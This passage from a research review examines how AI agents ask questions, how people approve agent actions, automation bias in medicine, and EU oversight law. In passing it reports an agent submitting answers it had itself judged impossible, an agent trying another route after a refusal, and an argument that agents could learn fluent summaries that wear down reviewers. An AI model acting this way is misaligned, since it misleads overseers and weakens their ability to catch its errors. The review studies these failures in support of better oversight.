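An agent that found four of five blockers by asking 50 questions would have a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, for an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The table also shows the share of tasks each agent passed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing information supplied and then with the option to ask for it.

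| Tasks | Model | Passed, full information | Passed, option to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
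| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The pass rates are so low partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker in a task. If it has a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it has only a 14% chance of finding all four in one attempt, and about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. Trinh and colleagues also selected tasks that agents almost never passed without asking, so the results show how agents perform when they need to ask, not how often ordinary work requires it.

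Newer models did better, especially on software. GPT-5.5 passed 27% of the SQL tasks and 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% of the software tasks for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 39% of the SQL tasks and 15% of the software tasks. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap may now be smaller.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models in the table asked fewer than two questions per task and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions on SQL tasks, many of them too broad to get an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck or that the task was impossible, but submitted an answer anyway. Detecting a gap and acting on it therefore seem to be separate skills.

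Training can help a model ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a new blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final bonus equal to the share of blockers found. Precision, recall and pass rates all rose on tasks held out from training. A model trained only on SQL tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about when to ask. But these rewards may encourage too many interruptions. Even without the final bonus, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a new blocker, a threshold that a busy engineer might find far too low.

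### Several agents sharing one person

That engineer may be supervising several agents that all have questions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study how to divide a supervisor's attention among them. In their mathematical model, each agent lacks one fact. It can search old records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask a person who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. The model applies a penalty for every period a task remains unfinished, and the penalty is larger for urgent tasks.

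Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score can always put questions in the best order if it is based on how urgent each question's task is and how likely the agent is to find the answer alone. In their counterexample, task A is urgent and has a 75% chance that a search will find the answer. Task B is less urgent and has a 10% chance. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer its question.

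| Waiting tasks | Expected cost if she answers A first | Expected cost if she answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B waiting, she should answer A first because it is urgent. If C is also waiting, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting for her. She should instead answer B while A's agent searches, because the search will probably succeed and leave her free to answer C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score based on each task alone cannot rank A above B in one case and below it in the other.

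Calculating the best plan for many tasks at once takes too long, so Wang and colleagues approximate it from pairs of tasks. Their Pairwise Coordination Policy calculates the penalty for each task if the person handled it alone, and for each pair if she handled both. The difference is the penalty added by sharing her time. Suppose two tasks need only her answer, she is available half the time, and each period of delay adds a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other. She answers the urgent one first, so the other waits two more periods on average, and sharing adds a penalty of 2. The policy sums these added penalties to estimate future penalties, then chooses the plan with the lowest total.

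In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible. This was 18% lower than when always asking about the most urgent task, 31% lower than when asking in random order, and 29% lower than when searching once before asking. Most of the reduction comes from weighing searches against questions. Compared with a policy that did this but ignored the sharing, the average cost was only 1.1% lower, though the difference grew to 12% with 48 tasks.

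Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four. When searches were expensive, the policy saved 11% compared with ignoring that the agents shared the person if she was available a quarter of the time, and nothing if she was always available. The 11% figure is uncertain because it comes from ten groups with widely varying results.

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time. An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, since it can work while it waits. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the person's chance of having to answer rose from 50% to 75% when the agent had one more unit of work to do, although the agent followed the best policy in both cases.

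### The oracle assumption returns

Both studies assume that the person's answers are correct. HiL-Bench's simulated human returns the exact stored answer to any question that targets a blocker, and in Wang and colleagues' study, the person's answer settles a question for good. This makes the results easier to interpret, because a failure can't be due to bad advice. But it also brings back the oracle assumption in a setting where the person may have forgotten what she wanted or never decided.

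HiL-Bench would need a simulated human who is sometimes wrong, vague or unable to answer, preferably with error rates taken from real engineers. If each answer were right 90% of the time, all four answers in a typical task would be right only 66% of the time, so even an agent that asked perfect questions would fail many tasks. The benchmark would also need evidence in the code or database that lets an agent catch some wrong answers, and a score that rewards it for checking. Ask-F1 gives full credit for a well-aimed question whatever the agent does with the reply. Some blockers should have no answer, so that the right response is to stop or choose an option that is easy to reverse.

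Wang and colleagues' model assumes that answers are correct and that successful searches never return outdated information, and they list both assumptions as limitations. To allow for wrong answers, the model would have to treat an answered question as only probably resolved, with a chance of rework later. If 20% of answers are wrong and each wrong answer leads to rework costing 5, the expected extra cost per answer is 1. An answer cost 0.5 in their main simulations, so its expected total cost would be 1.5, and agents should search more before asking. The model would also need to let agents verify an answer or ask someone else, and to account for the mistakes people make when questions pile up and they hurry.

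### How people respond to frequent requests

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed how people use Claude Code, a programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or ask for approval (11%). Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

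An approval request differs from a question about a missing fact. The agent already has a planned action, such as a command that deletes files, and the person's job is to catch a mistake. The request is worthwhile only if

$$\text{chance of danger} \times \text{chance she catches it} \times \text{harm} > \text{cost of asking}.$$

People can be very unlikely to catch a dangerous command when asked to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the harm from a dangerous command is 10,000 times as bad as the interruption from a request, asking a reviewer who catches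 every dangerous command is justified when more than one command in 10,000 is dangerous. That threshold rises to one in 1,360 for a reviewer who catches 13.6% of them, and to one in 500 for a reviewer who catches 5%.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making that check the default, and the testers, who were not working on their own code, had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting a real project. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to either of these factors. It is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many.

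Ordinary use is harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command, but most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which suggests that they pay more attention when a request is about the direction of the work. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and after 750 sessions they do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may be watching the agent and stepping in instead of approving each step.

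Being careful about code doesn't seem to make people careful about approving an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use doesn't seem to explain it. 57% of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, so most were not opposed to interruptions in general.

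Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the user couldn't tell from the request what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

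Some tools use past approvals to decide what to allow in future, as if each approval were a considered judgment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Refusals can be ambiguous too. One developer interviewed for that study refused several requests, saw the agent try another route, and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

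Developers of these tools are trying to reduce the number of requests. One approach is a sandbox, a restricted area where commands can run without affecting the rest of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut requests in Claude Code by 84%, but notes that a sandbox protects users only if it is set up correctly. Another is to have software screen each action and involve the person only when it can't find a safe alternative. Cursor, whose programming tool has such a mode, reports that about 7% of chats in that mode are interrupted at least once. Fewer requests should leave people more time for each one, but a low interruption rate could also mean that the software is letting dangerous actions through.

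## How working with AI changes the person's judgment

People who supervise a system that rarely needs help get little practice at helping it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft cockpits. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves an operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But skills fade without use, and handling a failure usually takes more skill than normal running does. The operator also knows less about the current state of the plant than someone running it by hand. Manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

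Checking the machine's decisions can be just as hard. If engineers installed a computer because it decides better than people do, the operator can't check it by working out the answer herself. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

A person's accuracy when judging cases alone can be a poor guide to her accuracy with an AI, because the AI's advice changes her answers and its past reliability affects how closely she looks.

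### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely.

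The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
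|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose an AI misreads 100 of 1,000 mammograms. If its advice had no influence, a reader who is right 80% of the time would let about 20 of those mistakes through. At the rates in the table, a very experienced reader would let about 55 through and an inexperienced one about 80. These rates may not carry over to a hospital, since the suggestions were wrong far more often than a useful product's would be. But automation bias also occurs in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart recordings that a machine had mislabeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

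### Anchoring

People may also give too much weight to advice without adopting it completely. Anchoring is the pull of a number or answer that a person has already seen, like the first population figure in O'Hagan's classroom experiment. Researchers often measure the pull of advice with

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final judgment} - \text{first judgment}}{\text{advice} - \text{first judgment}}.$$

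In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, although they had already made their own assessments. A weight of 0.5 means that a pathologist moves halfway from her own estimate to the AI's. For example, she first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI estimates 60%, and she settles on 40%. Anchoring was stronger under time pressure.

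Moving halfway toward the advice can be reasonable. If the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate and err independently, the average of their estimates is better than either one. But she may move just as far when the advice is bad, and time pressure makes this more likely because it leaves her less time to evaluate the advice.

### Watching for rare failures

An AI that is nearly always right gives people little reason to keep checking it. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators can rely on an automatic alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

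Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the image on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

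Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than participants who had not yet seen its advice. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterward that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when the researchers specifically asked about changes.

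Following the AI might have seemed sensible on each recording. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone, believes the AI's stated accuracy of 96%, and assumes that her mistakes and the AI's are independent. She should expect to disagree with the AI on 27% of recordings and expect it to be right in 89% of those disagreements, so deferring is the better choice each time.

But the rise in disagreements should make her suspicious of the AI. If its accuracy falls to 50%, she will disagree with it on about five recordings in ten instead of three. If it falls to zero, she will disagree on seven or eight. The participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. Among those who classified each recording before seeing the AI's advice, confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, although those answers had not become significantly less accurate.

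Software can count disagreements more reliably than a busy doctor. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. They also acknowledge that the AI in their experiment deteriorated within a single session, always in the same order, and that participants had little information about the patients. A real malfunction might be subtler, and doctors would have to notice it after months of good performance and while treating other patients.

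### Judging before seeing the advice

One popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that requires people to think about a case instead of just accepting a recommendation. Half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment answered first. The researchers had predicted that this would be protective, but it didn't improve final accuracy overall. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the block, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm.

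Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, also compared the two orders. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and 153 primary care doctors to diagnose a wider range of skin diseases. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. However, more participants were "deferential", meaning never right when the AI was wrong, when they saw the AI's answer first. Their share was higher by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, which could be due to chance, and by 19 points among doctors who received written explanations from a language model. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians judge first.

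The measure of deference is weak for the doctors because it counts them as deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Each doctor saw two or three such cases, and without AI the doctors named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. A doctor who ignored the AI completely would therefore still count as deferential about 70% to 80% of the time.

A third trial slightly favored the opposite order, though the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. *From Tool to Teammate* gave clinicians a chatbot customized for collaborating on diagnoses. Those who consulted the chatbot first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians who used conventional resources, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher.

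These results conflict less than they seem to. When the AI's advice is usually good, deferring to it raises average accuracy, so an order of presentation that encourages deference can appear harmless or even helpful. The harm occurs mostly in cases the AI gets wrong, which were a minority in the dermatology study. In that study, participants who saw the AI's answer first also reconsidered each case with the answer hidden, which may have reduced its influence.

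The heart-sound experiment contained far more wrong advice, so judging first had a better chance to help. But participants still saw the AI's answer before giving their final one. When it differed from theirs, they had to decide which was wrong, and they had read that the AI was 96% accurate. A doctor who switched to the AI's wrong answer would lose the benefit of having judged first.

The system can still use a doctor's first opinion even if she abandons it. Software could combine her first answer with the AI's prediction, as Steyvers and colleagues did with answers from people who had not seen advice. It could also use her first answers to estimate her accuracy without AI and to count how often she and the AI disagree. A hospital that records only final decisions loses this information, which is a good reason to ask doctors to judge first even if doing so doesn't improve their own decisions.

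### Explanations

Seeing why an AI reached its answer might help a doctor notice when its reasoning is bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023, before their study of withheld predictions. As Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, sometimes with predictions from a reasonably accurate AI and sometimes from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest x-ray that the AI had relied on. For a biased model, the heatmap might highlight irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density.

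Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with it.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. To recognize bias from a heatmap, a clinician has to understand both what it shows and why that is a bad sign, and two thirds of these clinicians did not know that an AI could be biased against particular groups of patients. Heatmaps may also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation similar to a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant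 further improvement.

Written explanations can make people follow wrong advice more often. In the dermatology study, all participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and some also saw a language model's written reasons. The table shows how the public's accuracy changed from their first judgments.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
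| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanations therefore raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At these rates, explanations raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI was right on 10 of every 12 photographs, so the explanations helped overall. But they are a poor choice for oversight, where the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

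Doctors in the same study lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices treat it as part of the evidence. This seems plausible, and medical students did defer more than doctors on the same task. But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose and may have been less resistant than they appeared. Written explanations did bring their confidence more closely in line with their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI.

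### Showing uncertainty or several options

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that an AI should also show how uncertain it is. The dermatology study is not encouraging, since members of the public who saw the AI's confidence still lost 14.6 points when it was wrong. But every version of the display showed the AI's confidence, so the loss might have been larger without it. A confidence figure can help people spot mistakes only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong, and GPT-5-mini's confidence was hardly lower in those cases.

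An AI could instead list several plausible answers, like KnowNo's prediction sets, which might anchor people less than a single recommendation. The closest evidence comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), in which some clinicians planning treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, saw a list of options to consider. The shift in their choices did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so a list does not automatically make people more selective about which advice they follow.

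The AI showed other clinicians in that study which options to avoid. When it wrongly advised against a good plan, that plan's share of choices fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Overall, these warnings changed decisions less than the other kinds of advice did. They would therefore limit both the damage from a bad AI and the benefit of a good one.

### Training and incentives

People who have been taught about AI's weaknesses can still show automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the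 cases.

Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. The trial does show that considerable automation bias can remain after such training, even when doctors are free to ignore the AI.

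Paying people for accuracy seems to help in some ways. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice made people less likely to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong. When paid for accuracy, people admitted this more often, with or without advice. Those who received advice were also more accurate when paid, and people requested it much less often. But advice still discouraged admissions of doubt when people were paid, so a system that relies on people to report their uncertainty should ask for it before showing its answer.

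### Loss of skill

Long-term use of AI might also make people worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* reports that the study covered 19 doctors at four centers in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

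The decline occurred at all four centers, though The Hospitalist notes that its size varied greatly. The study was an observational comparison of two periods, so something else may have changed between them, such as the doctors' workload. It lasted only from September 2021 to March 2022, a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully because they had grown used to the AI's help.

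A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, some before they had AI, some while they used it, and some after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

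| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, the AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse afterward than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after AI than before, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. A lasting decline that large is therefore unlikely for the experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

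Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their performance in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI, since it did not improve their results. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady over three years of use. An editorial about it is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may have improved over such a long period anyway.

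The Polish setting is more relevant to oversight because a supervisor usually works with the AI every day and has to manage without its help when it fails. Even a temporary decline would affect her when she most needs her own skill.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while checking plans, tool use and results that appear faster than she can read them. She begins to approve requests out of habit and loses track of what the agent is doing. Because the agent also does the work that used to keep her skills sharp, she becomes less able to spot its mistakes.

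They add that the damage could spread through training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a tired user who approves any fluent plan rewards the agent for fluency. Later versions could then write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careful review even less likely.

The medical trials support part of this argument. People often follow wrong advice, and few noticed when an AI for heart sounds stopped working. The closest evidence about agents is the study of approval requests, in which testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But that decline happened within hours and could be due to fatigue or habit, so it doesn't show that testers lost the ability to recognize a dangerous command.

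The claim about lasting damage is much less certain. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers' accounts of losing focus and a study that found weaker connections between brain regions in people writing essays with a language model. Reduced brain activity during an easier task doesn't show that someone has become worse at the harder one. The colonoscopy studies measured ability more directly, but their results conflict. Most of this research also concerns people who use AI to do their own work. A reviewer who checks an agent's output but still regularly does the same work herself might keep her skills. The proposed effect on training reasonably extends what researchers know about biased raters, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

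They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent carries out a series of actions that she has to follow and authorize as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but only studies that follow the same overseers for months could show whether their oversight gets better or worse.

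Mitchell and colleagues recommend several remedies. One is to have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, but this did not protect the doctors in the heart-sound experiment. Another is to interrupt important approvals with questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Kelly and Mandel found little evidence that a similar prompt cures overconfidence, so developers should test these questions before relying on them.

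The case for regular practice without AI is stronger. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. If Pedersen and colleagues are right that any decline fades once the AI is removed, occasional unassisted work might be enough to prevent it. No trial described here has tested this, and a hospital would have to weigh the benefit against the growths that less experienced doctors miss without AI.

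Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. A missed error could trigger a break or more training, even if the user hasn't noticed that her attention is slipping. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Employers could reduce that risk by telling users afterward which errors were planted. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could also use the results to judge staff, which would give people a reason to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

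## Showing that human oversight reduces harm

European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems that could injure people or violate their rights. It specifies what the overseer must be able to do, but not how many of the system's mistakes she must catch.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in medicine, hiring, credit scoring and education. In the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

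- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button that brings it to a safe halt.

All five describe what a person is in a position to do. A hospital that provided a clear manual, a warning about automation bias, an override option and a stop button might appear to comply whether its radiologists caught 90% of the AI's mistakes or 10%. A regulator could argue that catching 10% is not "effective" oversight, but the article gives no figure to support that.

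Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement. The doctors in Pakistan who followed flawed ChatGPT recommendations had taken a 20-hour course on AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) asks whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. The paper proposes that technical standards refer to current research on how people use AI.

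Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. AI in machinery will follow adapted rules under the machinery regulation, also by August 2028.

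A system that is on the market before its compliance date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A company that starts selling an x-ray tool in July 2028 could therefore keep selling the same design to private hospitals for years without meeting Article 14.

The EU cited late technical standards as a main reason for the delay. These standards will tell developers how to comply, and one of them could set a minimum catch rate. The natural place for it is prEN 18229-1, a European draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, but no finished standard had set such a rate when the EU postponed the rules. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a guideline on Article 14, though a national guideline doesn't carry the same legal weight as a European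 standard.

Regulators will also have to decide what counts as evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but finding out whether people press it at the right time takes an experiment.

The UK has no equivalent of Article 14. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports the committee's conclusion that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing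 in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and enough time to act on that view. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, already expects human involvement in automated hiring to cover every candidate, not only those with high scores. This is a sensible condition for any kind of oversight. If a recruiter reviews only the candidates that the software recommends, she can reject unsuitable ones but can't reconsider anyone the software wrongly turned down.

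### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Some critics think that requiring a human overseer can do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasized that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes. Most of the evidence, he says, suggests that they can't do so reliably and that they often reject good recommendations and accept bad ones.

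Green's more serious charge is that these policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. For example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court acknowledged that the score was imperfect, but reasoned that judges could use their discretion in each case. If judges are poor at telling good scores from bad ones, their discretion doesn't protect the defendant, and the court's reasoning shields the score from scrutiny. It also shifts blame for a bad outcome from the people who built or bought the algorithm to the person who was supposed to catch its mistake. Rules against "solely" automated decisions can even encourage agencies to avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything.

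The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached a similar view in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It warns that relying on a human as the final safeguard risks legitimizing defective systems. One of its examples is a Polish program that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they would get. Advisers had the authority to override the classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

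One reply to Green is that the claim about the evidence is too general. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Another reply is that the AI Act does not offer oversight as a substitute for a good system. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy.

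Rebecca Crootof and colleagues argued in 2023 that people in the loop can serve purposes other than correcting errors. As Crick summarizes their work, someone may be there to justify a decision, to be accountable for it or to slow it down. Serving these purposes can be worthwhile even if accuracy doesn't improve. But a hospital that keeps a doctor in the loop so that patients have someone to talk to should not count her as protection against the AI's mistakes unless it has tested whether she catches them.

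Johann Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or biased. As the EDPS describes the proposal, organizations would rotate overseers, have several people share decisions, let those affected go to court, and publish the results of tests of their oversight. But the EDPS also cites experiments in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending received recommendations either from an AI designed to reduce bias or from one without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Adding more reviewers from the same organization might therefore reproduce its bias instead of correcting it.

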